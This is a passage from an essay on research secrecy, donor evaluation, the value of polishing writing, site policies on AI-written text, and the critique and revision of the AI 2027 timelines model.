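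The Convergence authors thought that a few researchers and an interested audience could keep a public discussion going, and one commenter put the minimum at about ten active people. But Dai had been posting his own strategic ideas and had received few replies from people who worked on strategy professionally. One of the authors guessed that this was because professionals at the large institutes could already get quick feedback from colleagues, and nobody in their main peer group expected them to write on LessWrong. If so, the people whose knowledge outsiders most lack will be the hardest to draw into a public discussion, and their absence will give their colleagues less reason to read it.

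### An institute that stopped publishing by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, went further than circulating drafts privately. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who then led MIRI, explained that most of its results would now stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The research was mathematics and software, not strategy, but he gave an unusually full account of why a research group might stop publishing and what the downsides would be.

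MIRI was trying to achieve what it called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares compared its work at the time to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those intuitions into a few equations, and most practical scientists could safely wait for the equations. Soares also thought that MIRI would make faster progress if it didn't have to spend time explaining and justifying its half-formed ideas to a wide audience. He had often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why they were written, so he doubted that these readers were getting much from its publications.

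Soares also worried about helping people build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. He could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that a programmer knows how large an error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so publishing an idea like that does not pose the danger he worried about. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. Soares thought this uncertainty called for delay, possibly a very long one.

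Fear of publishing something dangerous also affected the research itself. Soares reported that he and his colleagues held back from whole lines of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a tedious process and general agreement, researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider whether to publish it later. The researchers' accounts are their own impressions, with no comparison group, but they agree with what Dai's respondents reported about casual remarks.

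Soares said he expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less feedback from visitors and people elsewhere, and could no longer speed up other people's work by sharing insights as they arose. Donors would have a harder time telling whether the research deserved their support, and secrecy would bring social and administrative burdens. MIRI would try to make up for some of the difficulty in recruiting, but he thought it would probably bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

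These drawbacks had kept the organization from adopting the policy years earlier, and it could do so now partly because money had become less of a constraint. A new group with no reserves or reputation, or a junior researcher who needs something to show a future employer, could not easily have made the same choice.

### How a donor judges work it cannot read

Every December from 2016, a forum author called Larks reviewed AI safety organisations to help donors choose among them. He compared what each had produced in the past year with its budget, counting mainly papers, partly because they are easier to measure than other activities. In his 2018 review, a month after MIRI's announcement, he found that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, with a few exceptions.

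Larks did not want donors to press researchers into revealing something dangerous for money, and he thought MIRI was in the sort of situation where secrecy might be necessary. But silence like MIRI's could also mean that a group had produced nothing worth publishing, enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or was doing something bad and did not want to be caught. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, so if donors fund anyone who says that their work is important and must stay secret, charlatans will say so too.

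A small calculation with invented numbers shows the donor's difficulty. Suppose half of the groups asking for money do good work, and that in a given year 90% of the good groups and 30% of the poor ones have something impressive to publish. Among groups that publish something impressive, the share that are good is:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Among groups that try to publish but have nothing impressive to show, the chance that a group is good is 12.5%. For a group that keeps everything secret as a matter of policy, the chance stays at 50%, since its silence is no evidence either way. The donor has no reason to think this group is bad, but still does better by giving to one with a 75% chance of being good. Secrecy also suits poor groups more than good ones, because it raises the estimate for a group with nothing impressive to show from 12.5% to 50% and lowers it for an impressive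 group from 75% to 50%. Once donors notice this, they should put a secretive group's chance of being good somewhat below 50%, unless it has a convincing independent reason for secrecy.

Larks reached much the same decision. He had given to MIRI for many years because he considered its work groundbreaking and hard to replace, but he could not "in good faith" do so that year, given how little it disclosed. Its large budget and reserves also counted against it. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had both published work he could read. In 2019 he again declined to fund MIRI for the same reason.

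Other donors were less troubled. MIRI (2018) opened its annual fundraiser four days after announcing the policy and raised $946,981 from 345 people and organisations. It passed its first target of $500,000 but missed its second of $1.2 million. The average gift was about $2,700, so many donors were probably individuals who couldn't inspect the research. According to the figures Larks collected, MIRI's spending then rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to about $6 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020, and it still had more than $13 million in cash and pledges. It might have raised more if it had kept publishing, but secrecy clearly didn't leave it short of money.

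The policy's effect on recruitment is harder to determine. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 a great year and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019. It counted three new research staff, but that count began in late 2017, nearly a year before the announcement. At least one later recruit announced that his research at MIRI would remain public by default, so the policy had exceptions for people who wanted to publish.

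In December 2020 MIRI disclosed that the main line of research it had pursued since 2017 was not making much progress, that it was changing direction, and that some staff would leave. Larks had published that year's review only days before and had to add a note about the news. A year earlier, he had read MIRI's annual summary, which suggested that progress had been slower than expected. He had no research to check the summary against, and he gave it little weight because he thought organisations' reports about themselves mostly reflect how keen they are to sell their work.

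The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since MIRI was attempting something very difficult and might have failed just as completely in public. But outsiders had no chance to notice the trouble sooner, or to avoid the same dead end if they were heading towards it.

### Do donors need a public text, or only access?

Donors who only need evidence may not need publication. Larks suggested that a large donor could read an organisation's secret work and confirm that it was worth supporting, and that smaller donors could then rely on this approval. He added that if MIRI was doing this, he had not been told. MIRI's staff had been generous with their time in trying to help him understand, but talking to researchers is a poor substitute for reading their work. He also considered giving only to people of impeccable honesty whose moral code the donor understood and trusted, but he did not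 think that MIRI or most other organisations met that standard.

Access to private work is most useful to a donor with the expertise to judge it and the independence to reject it. Expertise and independence can conflict, because the people who know a small field best usually know one another. Larks preferred public evidence partly for this reason. In his view, inside information always favours one's social circle, and funders who rely on spotting clever individuals give too much to their friends and to good talkers. He accepted that relying on public evidence meant missing some relevant facts, and mentioned Dai's point that much discussion now happened in private documents.

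Even complete access may not protect a donor from the researchers' optimism. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon, and the people there could read all of it. A donor who spent a week with them might well have formed the same impression.

A public text lets the donor use other people's criticism as well as their own judgement. Larks didn't claim to have checked the proofs in the papers he reviewed. But in 2019 two academic philosophers published critiques of a decision theory that MIRI had developed in public before the new policy. Larks thought their objections to the theory itself failed, but the critiques convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were arguing against. He suspected that secrecy had since made MIRI's isolation from academic work worse. A donor reading the same theory under a promise of confidentiality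 would probably have missed the misunderstanding, and could not have asked a philosopher to look for it.

Criticism also has to be public for this to work. Larks recalled several occasions when people he respected persuaded him that work he had admired was very bad, and he had learned their opinion only by chance. An invited reader may leave a devastating comment on a private draft, and a donor who later sees the finished text, with the author's reputation behind it, won't know about the comment. Roodman's review of Cotra's draft, which long stayed private, shows that such comments can be careful enough to be worth publishing separately.

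The balance also depends on an organisation's age. Larks compared charities to companies, which begin with a few investors who know the founders and later raise money from the public based on their results. A new group has no results, so people who know it well should fund it. As its record grows, it can turn to donors who know it less well. MIRI, founded in 2000, was moving in the opposite direction under its new policy, asking small donors for trust that usually requires personal acquaintance.

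Access to rough strategic models is more useful to donors than access to MIRI's research. Larks admitted that as a non-expert he found strategic writing easier to evaluate than technical work, although he thought it less valuable. A foundation director who receives a private version of the $10 million model can follow each step and question the author about the estimates. That may be all the director needs to make a grant. But the groups working on risk A then lose money because of an argument they have never seen, and they may be best placed to find the error in it.

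Small donors can delegate the problem. In 2019 Larks planned for the first time to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers choose grants for contributors. He hadn't agreed with all of its grants, but it could find and support small projects that individual donors could not reach. A contributor then has to judge the managers instead of the research, which is difficult unless the managers explain their decisions publicly.

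For several years Larks did part of this work for other donors. One reader said that his 2020 review had helped them assess organisations quickly for a donation-matching campaign, and another that it had moved them further towards the Long-Term Future Fund. In a later edition he warned readers that he had many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, and that they should assume he might have one with any organisation he discussed. Readers could still check his verdicts against the published papers, which they couldn't have done if he had endorsed secret work. He eventually stopped writing the reviews, explaining that they had become a huge and somewhat painful job and that he had never been sure how many people they helped. A later survey of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, notes that, unlike "the late Larks reviews", it doesn't mainly aim to direct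 donations.

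## How much polish is worth the author's time?

An author can save readers work by polishing a text before publishing it, much as Larks read AI safety papers so that other donors would not have to. Polishing means checking the claims, putting them in a sensible order, adding sources and explaining clearly. But it takes hours that could go into new research, so the author has to decide when to stop.

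### Who pays for unclear writing

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) describe a trade-off between the effort an author puts into explaining an idea and the effort a reader needs to understand it. They call this effort interpretive labour. The author explains the idea only once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, and he calculated that saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total.

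Research debt is the interpretive labour that authors have left undone. The name comes from programmers, who speak of technical debt when they write software in a way that is quick now and causes trouble later. The debt costs more as a field grows. If N researchers all need to follow each other's work, each one explains their own ideas once and has to understand those of everybody else:

hours per researcher = hours spent explaining + (N − 1) × hours spent understanding each colleague

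If 11 researchers each spend 10 hours writing up a model and 4 hours understanding each colleague's, each spends 50 hours in total. If they spend 20 hours on the write-up instead, and this halves the reading time, the total falls to 40 hours each. In a field of 51 people, the same change reduces each person's total from 210 hours to 120. Olah and Carter think that researchers who can't keep up with everyone respond by specialising, and that the field then fragments. This would be especially harmful in strategy research, where a single argument often crosses several disciplines.

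"Research Debt" accepts that young ideas naturally go through a stage of debt, much like early prototypes in engineering. It argues that the trouble starts when researchers publish a rough version and move on. Often somebody has a much better version of an idea than the public one but hasn't shared it, sometimes because journals don't publish that kind of work.

### When polish pays for itself

Few strategic models will ever have 100,000 readers. For a smaller audience, a simple rule says that polish pays when:

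number of readers × time saved per reader > author's extra time

Suppose twelve more hours of work on the $10 million model would save each reader six minutes. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so the work saves as much time as it takes if 120 people read the model. A memo for five colleagues falls far short of that. A forum post might reach 120 readers, but the author has to guess the number in advance.

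The two posts on AI risk that took Karnofsky more than 70 hours would have needed a larger audience. If his care saved each reader ten minutes, it would take 420 readers to make up for 70 hours. This counts all of his time as polish, but some of it must have gone into a first draft. If the draft took 20 hours, 300 readers would make up for the remaining 50. However, the 70 hours leave out the time that many other people spent on the posts.

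An author can also apply the rule to each hour of polishing separately. With 50 readers, the twelve hours would save only five hours of reading in total. But perhaps half of that saving comes from the first hour, in which the author writes a summary and puts all the guesses in one list. That hour is worth spending, because it saves readers two and a half hours. The other eleven hours also save two and a half hours, and would need 220 readers to break even, so they are not worth the author's time.

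These numbers are invented, and the rule values everyone's time equally. It ignores readers who give up or misunderstand, but a foundation director who misreads the model and funds the wrong programme loses much more than six minutes. It also doesn't count the mistakes an author finds while polishing, which is how Open Philanthropy found many of its own.

Olah and Carter would also question whether polish comes after the thinking is done. They argue that explaining an idea well often transforms it, and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. An author who can't explain something well often doesn't understand it as well as they could. In that case, some of the twelve hours improve the model itself, and would be worth spending even if nobody else read it.

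### Drafts that never get finished

An author who plans to polish a draft may never publish it. *The benefits of distillation in research*, an EA Forum post about how clearer communication could speed up research, opens with a note that its author wrote it six months earlier, never felt satisfied with it and more or less forgot about it. They eventually released it as it was.

A second calculation accounts for the risk that an author who insists on polishing won't finish every draft. Suppose a rough version is worth 60% as much to each reader as a polished one. Publishing ten rough drafts then gives readers as much value as six polished texts, which is more than they would get if the author polished and published only five. Publishing rough versions is better for readers whenever the author would finish polishing fewer than 60% of the drafts.

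This is also only an illustration, and it leaves out delay, errors and competition for readers' attention. Delay makes rough drafts more attractive. If polished texts arrive after some funding decisions and so lose a fifth of their value, publishing rough drafts is better unless the author would finish polishing at least 75% of them. Errors strengthen the case for polishing. Suppose that one rough draft in ten contains a mistake that polishing would have caught, and that such a draft does as much harm as a polished text does good. Without any delay, the average value of a rough draft then falls from 60% to 44% of a polished text's value, and the share of drafts the author must finish for polishing to be worthwhile falls by the same amount.

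Readers' time is also limited. If a rough draft takes 30 minutes to read and a polished one takes 24, the ten rough drafts take five hours and the five polished ones take two. Readers who would otherwise have spent the extra three hours on something better may be worse off. The 60% rule therefore works best where few people are writing and readers have time to spare.

An author can post the rough version first and polish it only if people are interested. The first readers still have to make the full effort to understand it, but the author doesn't waste twelve hours polishing a model that nobody wants.

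### How much does formal review change a text?

Academic journals require more polish than forums do, and preprints show what a paper looked like before a journal published it. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, scored biomedical papers on whether they reported basic details, such as which statistical test the researchers used and where their animals came from. They compared 76 preprints from the server bioRxiv with 76 journal articles from the same year. The journal articles reported 72% of the applicable items on average, and the preprints 67%. They also compared 56 preprints with their own published versions and found nearly the same difference. The published versions scored 4.7 percentage points higher, which is roughly one more item out of the 26 or so that applied to each paper.

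The clearest improvement from preprint to published version was in conflict-of-interest statements, which journals commonly require when authors submit a paper. Without that item, the difference between the two fell to 3.3 points. In 15 of the 56 pairs the published version scored lower than the preprint, although some of these drops may only reflect inconsistent scoring. The scorers found information easier to locate in the published versions, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but saw no clear difference in how well the titles and abstracts conveyed the findings. They could usually recognise a journal article from its layout, which may have influenced their ratings.

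A quick formatting choice was associated with a difference at least as large. Preprints with figures in the text scored about six points higher than those with figures at the end. Carneiro and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and authors who place figures carefully may be more careful about everything else. But the result fits the idea that an author can get much of the benefit of polish in the first hour.

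A paper can report every item on a checklist and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared the abstracts of 184 biomedical preprints with those of the versions journals had published by the end of April 2020. A main conclusion underwent a major change in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but only one of the 184 contradicted its preprint. More than half slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion. The median wait for the journal version was 19 days for the COVID-19 papers and 101 days for the rest.

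Brierley and colleagues also used software to measure how much of the wording had changed, but the amount of rewording was a poor guide to changes in meaning. Some authors rearranged an abstract heavily without affecting its conclusions, while others made a major change to a conclusion with very little new wording. An author who spends twelve hours improving sentences may therefore leave the errors in place, and an hour spent checking one assumption may help the reader more than any amount of rewriting.

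Neither study can separate the effect of peer review from that of colleagues' comments or the author's own second thoughts. Brierley and colleagues included only papers that journals had published quickly, so they missed preprints that referees rejected or took a year to approve, which may have been worse. In the other study, preprints that no journal had published by the end of 2018 scored nearly eight points lower than the rest. Journals may do more good by rejecting papers than by improving the ones they accept, although some of the unpublished preprints may never have been submitted.

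These results may not carry over to strategic models. Most researchers who post biomedical preprints are already writing for a journal and know what its referees will expect, so they do much of the polishing before posting. Someone sharing a rough model has usually done much less, which leaves more for a reviewer to improve. But the reviewer also has less to check the work against. A biologist can check whether a paper describes its method and whether the data support the conclusion, while a strategic model may depend on a guess about how governments will behave in ten years. A referee can ask the author to state that guess clearly, but may have no better one to offer.

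The small number of changes doesn't prove that the preprints were sound, because referees may have missed errors, as Roodman's review of the prison research suggests. Peer review, which critics have called for, might well have helped AI 2027, but we can't tell from the biomedical figures how many mistakes it would have caught.

### Do professionals owe their readers clear writing?

Some people who work on AI safety think that anyone paid to do research, or hoping to be, should polish their writing even if amateurs don't. They regard researchers as professional writers, whose discoveries are of little use if nobody can tell what they found or why it matters. They also hope to interest the much larger machine learning community, whose members have no particular reason to struggle through a stranger's notes. A donor who pays a researcher's salary could add that it covers the time needed to write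 clearly.

The usual reply is that high standards silence people. Someone with many ideas but little energy may publish nothing if the only respectable option is a finished essay. The EA Forum's guide to its norms, begun by Lizka Vaintrob and since revised by others, agrees: "We'd rather see an idea presented imperfectly than not see it at all." It suggests posting especially rough ideas as Shortform, a format for brief or exploratory notes. *How to use the Forum* adds that, in its moderators' experience, most people overestimate how strict the site is. If so, standards deter even people who already meet them, and an appeal addressed to professionals may also discourage newcomers.

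The two positions are compatible if the duty depends on the author's circumstances. A salaried researcher with a thousand regular readers easily passes the break-even point and has time to polish. A student with twenty readers doesn't, and may learn more by posting a rough model and writing another.

A sense of duty may not be enough to persuade the professionals, though. In Olah and Carter's experience, most good researchers neglect explanation because it isn't worth taking time away from getting results. They think many people would like to specialise in explaining research, but almost no one does because there is no career path and the work doesn't count as a real contribution. If an organisation follows Rozendal and colleagues' advice to reward provisional write-ups but rewards nothing beyond them, it should expect to get many first drafts and see few of them finished.

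### When a machine can supply the prose

Clear prose used to be evidence that its author was careful. Suppose half of all authors are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones wrote fluently. A reader of a fluent text could be 80% confident that its author was careful. If a language model allows 80% of the careless authors to write just as fluently, that confidence drops back to 50%, and fluent prose is no longer evidence of care.

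Language models also change the break-even calculation. If using one cuts the twelve hours of polish to one, and readers still save six minutes each, ten readers are enough. But readers who don't know whether the author means every sentence may have to check more of the text. If the checking takes five minutes, each reader saves only one minute, and it takes 60 readers to make up for the author's hour. If it takes six minutes or more, no audience is large enough. Readers can also ask a language model to tidy up a rough draft, so an author with little time may help them more by publishing their own untidy notes.

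LessWrong's first rules for writing with AI were meant to ensure that authors still spent some time on their posts. Authors were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words (an hour for a 3,000-word post), leave out anything they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which introduced new rules in 2026, acknowledges that the last condition amounted to a ban. The moderators had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

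Under the 2026 rules, authors must put machine-written text in a visibly separate block that names the model. The requirement also covers text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, and text that a model wrote and a person revised. Light editing by a model is exempt, and so are facts and arguments found with a model's help, as long as authors explain them in their own words. A program screens new posts and rejects those that seem too machine-written outside the marked blocks, even when the author is well established.

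The moderators mainly want a post to be testimony from its author. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author shouldn't have to reply that a language model phrased it that way and they aren't that confident. The moderators warn that a language model asked only to edit a text often alters its meaning by adding qualifications or changing words, and that authors easily overlook this. The concern applies strongly to informal strategic models, because many of their inputs are the author's judgement. If a language model changes "B may be more tractable" to "B is far more tractable", a donor who trusts the author's judgement may move money because of a view the author never held.

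Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, objected that the rules treat very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a full draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. On his reading, he would have had to label several popular posts as machine-written, and readers would have taken the label to mean they could ignore the posts. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even highly rated users often got it wrong. The moderators still considered Nanda's posts acceptable, and their detector had given each of his posts a score of zero.

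The exchange shows a limit of the LessWrong rules. The detector measures how machine-like the prose is, so its score doesn't show whether the author has thought about the claims. The rules allow an author to take a whole argument from a language model and rewrite it personally. Rewriting makes the author go through the argument once, which some readers value as proof of work, but the author can do it without checking whether the argument is true.

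The EA Forum's guide allows AI help with writing but requires a note at the top if machine-generated text makes up more than 10% of a post. The guide says this policy may change soon. Adding a note takes less work than putting machine-generated text in separate blocks, and it doesn't interrupt the post. However, readers can learn little from the note about which claims the author has considered, and the site relies largely on authors to report the percentage honestly.

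According to *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv now accepts review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators previously admitted such papers at their own discretion. In the announcement, as quoted by HKUST Library, arXiv blames language models for making papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. arXiv complained that many of the submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reports.

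Review articles and position papers are the academic forms closest to a strategic model, which also draws existing knowledge together and argues for a course of action without new experimental results. A researcher who writes up such a model as a computer science paper can no longer use arXiv to get early comments, because arXiv requires these papers to pass peer review first, which can take months. Stanford authors can instead post them in the Stanford Digital Repository, which immediately assigns a permanent identifier so that others can cite them. Independent researchers have no such university service and may have to use a forum. arXiv also requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

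In 2026 arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors who submit machine-written material without checking it. Authors may still use AI tools, but they are responsible for everything they submit. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that after the ban, these authors can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence" before they can act. CERN Courier's (2026) examples are references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it on a large scale.

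Even perfect enforcement would stop few bad strategic models. A moderator can prove that a reference is fake, but the claim that each million dollars removes 10% of a risk looks the same whether the author spent a month investigating it or a language model made it up.

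## What goes wrong when a rough model is taken too seriously?

The 10% figure for risk B in the $10 million example is a guess, as its author knows. A director who tells the board that B should get $7 million will probably not mention the guess, and a board member who repeats the split to another foundation may never have heard of it. Because a number is shorter than its caveats, people often repeat it without them. Cotra was guarding against this when she asked readers not to post her key graphs on social media.

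The other foundation may then make its own estimate, but with the published one already in mind. People tend to adjust too little from a number they already have, which psychologists call anchoring. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, even though the wheel was irrelevant to the question. A respected researcher's published estimate is relevant, so readers have a good reason to stay near it and may not notice when they stay too near.

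Copied estimates also make a field look more certain than it is. Suppose ten forecasters each predict when a technology will arrive, and each is typically wrong by 10 years. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 3.2 years. If the forecasters have borrowed from each other, their errors are correlated, and the formula is:

typical error of the average = typical individual error × √((1 + (number of forecasters − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of forecasters)

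With a correlation of 0.5, the average of the ten is typically wrong by 7.4 years, and adding more forecasters could not bring that below 7.1. An outsider who sees ten similar dates can't tell which case applies.

When somebody finds a mistake in a famous model, people in the field who never used it may lose credibility too, because most outsiders can't assess a whole field and judge it by the work they have heard of.

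### What AI 2027 claimed

The scenario AI 2027 is a good place to look for these effects, because Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published the model and code behind it, answered critics and kept revising. Released in April 2025, the scenario describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. It has two endings, and what governments do determines whether the AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and a video about the scenario later drew millions of views.

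Five research supplements accompanied the story. In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement about dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch tried to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that is efficient enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers using 5% of its computing power.

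Their first method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. In March 2025 the figure for 80% reliability was 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of human work on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The second method, which Lifland preferred, starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. It then adds time for harder things, such as working in a huge codebase or without feedback.

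Their median dates were as follows.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| RE-Bench plus further gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After adjusting for everything else | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The ranges around these medians were very wide. Lifland's adjusted forecast had an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. The claim was therefore that 2027 was one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, and none of the adjusted forecasts put the chance of one by then above 50%.

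Kokotajlo had chosen 2027 because it was his median when the project began. By the time of publication his median had moved to 2028, partly because of the timelines model. The team considered moving the story to 2028, but decided that this would take a lot of work and change none of its implications. Instead, they kept 2027 in the title and explained in the website's first footnote that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the scenario. Kokotajlo later said that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference.

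### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines model that was nearly as long as the original write-up. He had been content to wait for the predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading, so he read the code. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out.

titotal's most important objection concerns the shape of the growth curve. If the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it needs about 16.3 doublings to grow from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years of work, which takes 73 months. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Adding them up gives:

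months needed for n doublings = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The 16.3 doublings now take 37 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take no more than 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from.

If the best AI system of 2025 could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds, one sixty-billionth of the real 15 minutes, AI would need almost 20 years to reach ten-year tasks at a steady doubling rate. On the faster curve, it would need just under 45 months, only eight months more than if it started from 15 minutes. When a Reddit user made this change in the original simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

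Lifland replied that nobody should give the faster curve the same probability at such a low starting point. He thought the case for acceleration was strongest at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the choice of 10%, which the original model treated as certain. The horizon reaches ten years after 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time, and after 28 months if each takes 15% less. Changing a parameter that nobody had measured could therefore move the date by almost two years.

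The data couldn't settle the question either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in the same year. The authors had also cited shorter gaps between training and release as evidence of acceleration. titotal pointed out that shorter gaps would make progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew the argument.

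### What the code did

titotal also found that the write-up and the code didn't match. The write-up describes fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which puts AI at the level of the best humans sometime in 2026. A reader would naturally assume that the simulation used this result. In fact, each forecaster entered a personal range of dates. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031, and the code never read the RE-Bench scores at all. Lifland said that the fitted curve had informed these judgements. titotal first called the passage a falsehood, then found the ranges in a table he had overlooked and apologised, but he still thought the write-up misleading.

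Another mismatch was a plain bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose that research goes at 1.1 times its ordinary speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. The authors meant to interpolate between the extra speeds, 0.1 and 7.5, but the code interpolated between the totals. Halfway along, this gives:

intended speed = 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

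speed in the code = √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

titotal had noticed a symptom of this. He ran the simulation backwards and found that AI research in 2022 must have gone at about 0.6 times its ordinary speed, which made the improvement since then far larger than the 3 to 30% that Jurkovic had estimated. Under the intended formula the speed can't fall below 1. In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the bug and said that it had shifted the median by about nine months.

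Most readers saw neither the code nor the supplement, but many saw a graph of a smooth curve rising through METR's data. The graph was on the website, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the story, shared versions of it. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the model and that he had intended it only to give a rough sense of the forecast, but Alexander had presented it as AI 2027's prediction. When a new AI system landed near the curve, readers could mistake this for evidence for the model.

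### Should anyone act on a model like this?

titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. He objected to people treating a "shoddy" toy model as rigorous research, attaching it to a short story and promoting it on podcasts. What he disliked most was that others then based life decisions on it. He said he had seen this happen, but he gave no examples or numbers.

Another forum author looked for such decisions and thought the ones they found were reasonable hedges. They thought being prepared justified saving less or putting off children for a few years. That conclusion seems hasty, because some people who put off having children will find they have waited too long.

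The same author argued more convincingly that someone who ignores every forecast still has an implicit model, usually that the next ten years will resemble the last ten. titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, but in AI policy there may not be any good ones. A person who expects transformative AI within a few years should perhaps get into state politics now, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to spend a long time acquiring expertise. A compromise plan might suit neither case, so even weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive is useful.

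One commenter asked which less shoddy models they should base their life decisions on. Another answered on titotal's behalf that people who have to decide should use many different models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027 very little weight. This advice only helps if the models are really different. Another reader observed that most serious forecasts since Cotra's started from computing power, and suspected that they agreed because they shared this starting point. He suggested building five simple models from different starting points, such as economics or the history of energy use, instead of refining one complicated model.

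FutureSearch's dissent fits this worry. Its forecasters put their own numbers into the AI 2027 framework, whose structure others had chosen, and got 2032. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a later explanation of their forecast, warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

A poor model can also be worse than none. Another participant in the same discussion gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* helped to justify austerity in Europe before others found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases, numbers gave a doubtful claim more authority than it would have had as an opinion. Eminent academics made both claims, so the danger isn't limited to forum posts.

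### The authors' reply and the revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and awarded him $500 from a bounty programme for finding mistakes. They agreed that the public graph didn't accurately represent the model and that perhaps the model shouldn't have included RE-Bench. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that it had been reasonable to publish with this level of polish. They argued that even a flawed model shows where an estimate comes from, and that titotal could criticise theirs only because they had released it. They believed it was the least bad timelines model available and invited others to make a better one.

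One reader was unimpressed by the last point, since a model can be better than the alternatives and still be bad. He gave some weight to the forecasters' intuitions because he respected their record. But he thought intuition was very different evidence from extending a measured trend, and that the presentation had blurred the two. Lifland accepted that the write-up lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on judgement. He had hesitated to add a warning because he feared readers outside his community would dismiss the forecast as useless. He and Jurkovic added one in December.

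Their first reply also said that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly, though Lifland later edited this to say that it might. A longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, concedes "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. Lifland and his co-authors still rejected most of titotal's criticisms and denied that the model was bad.

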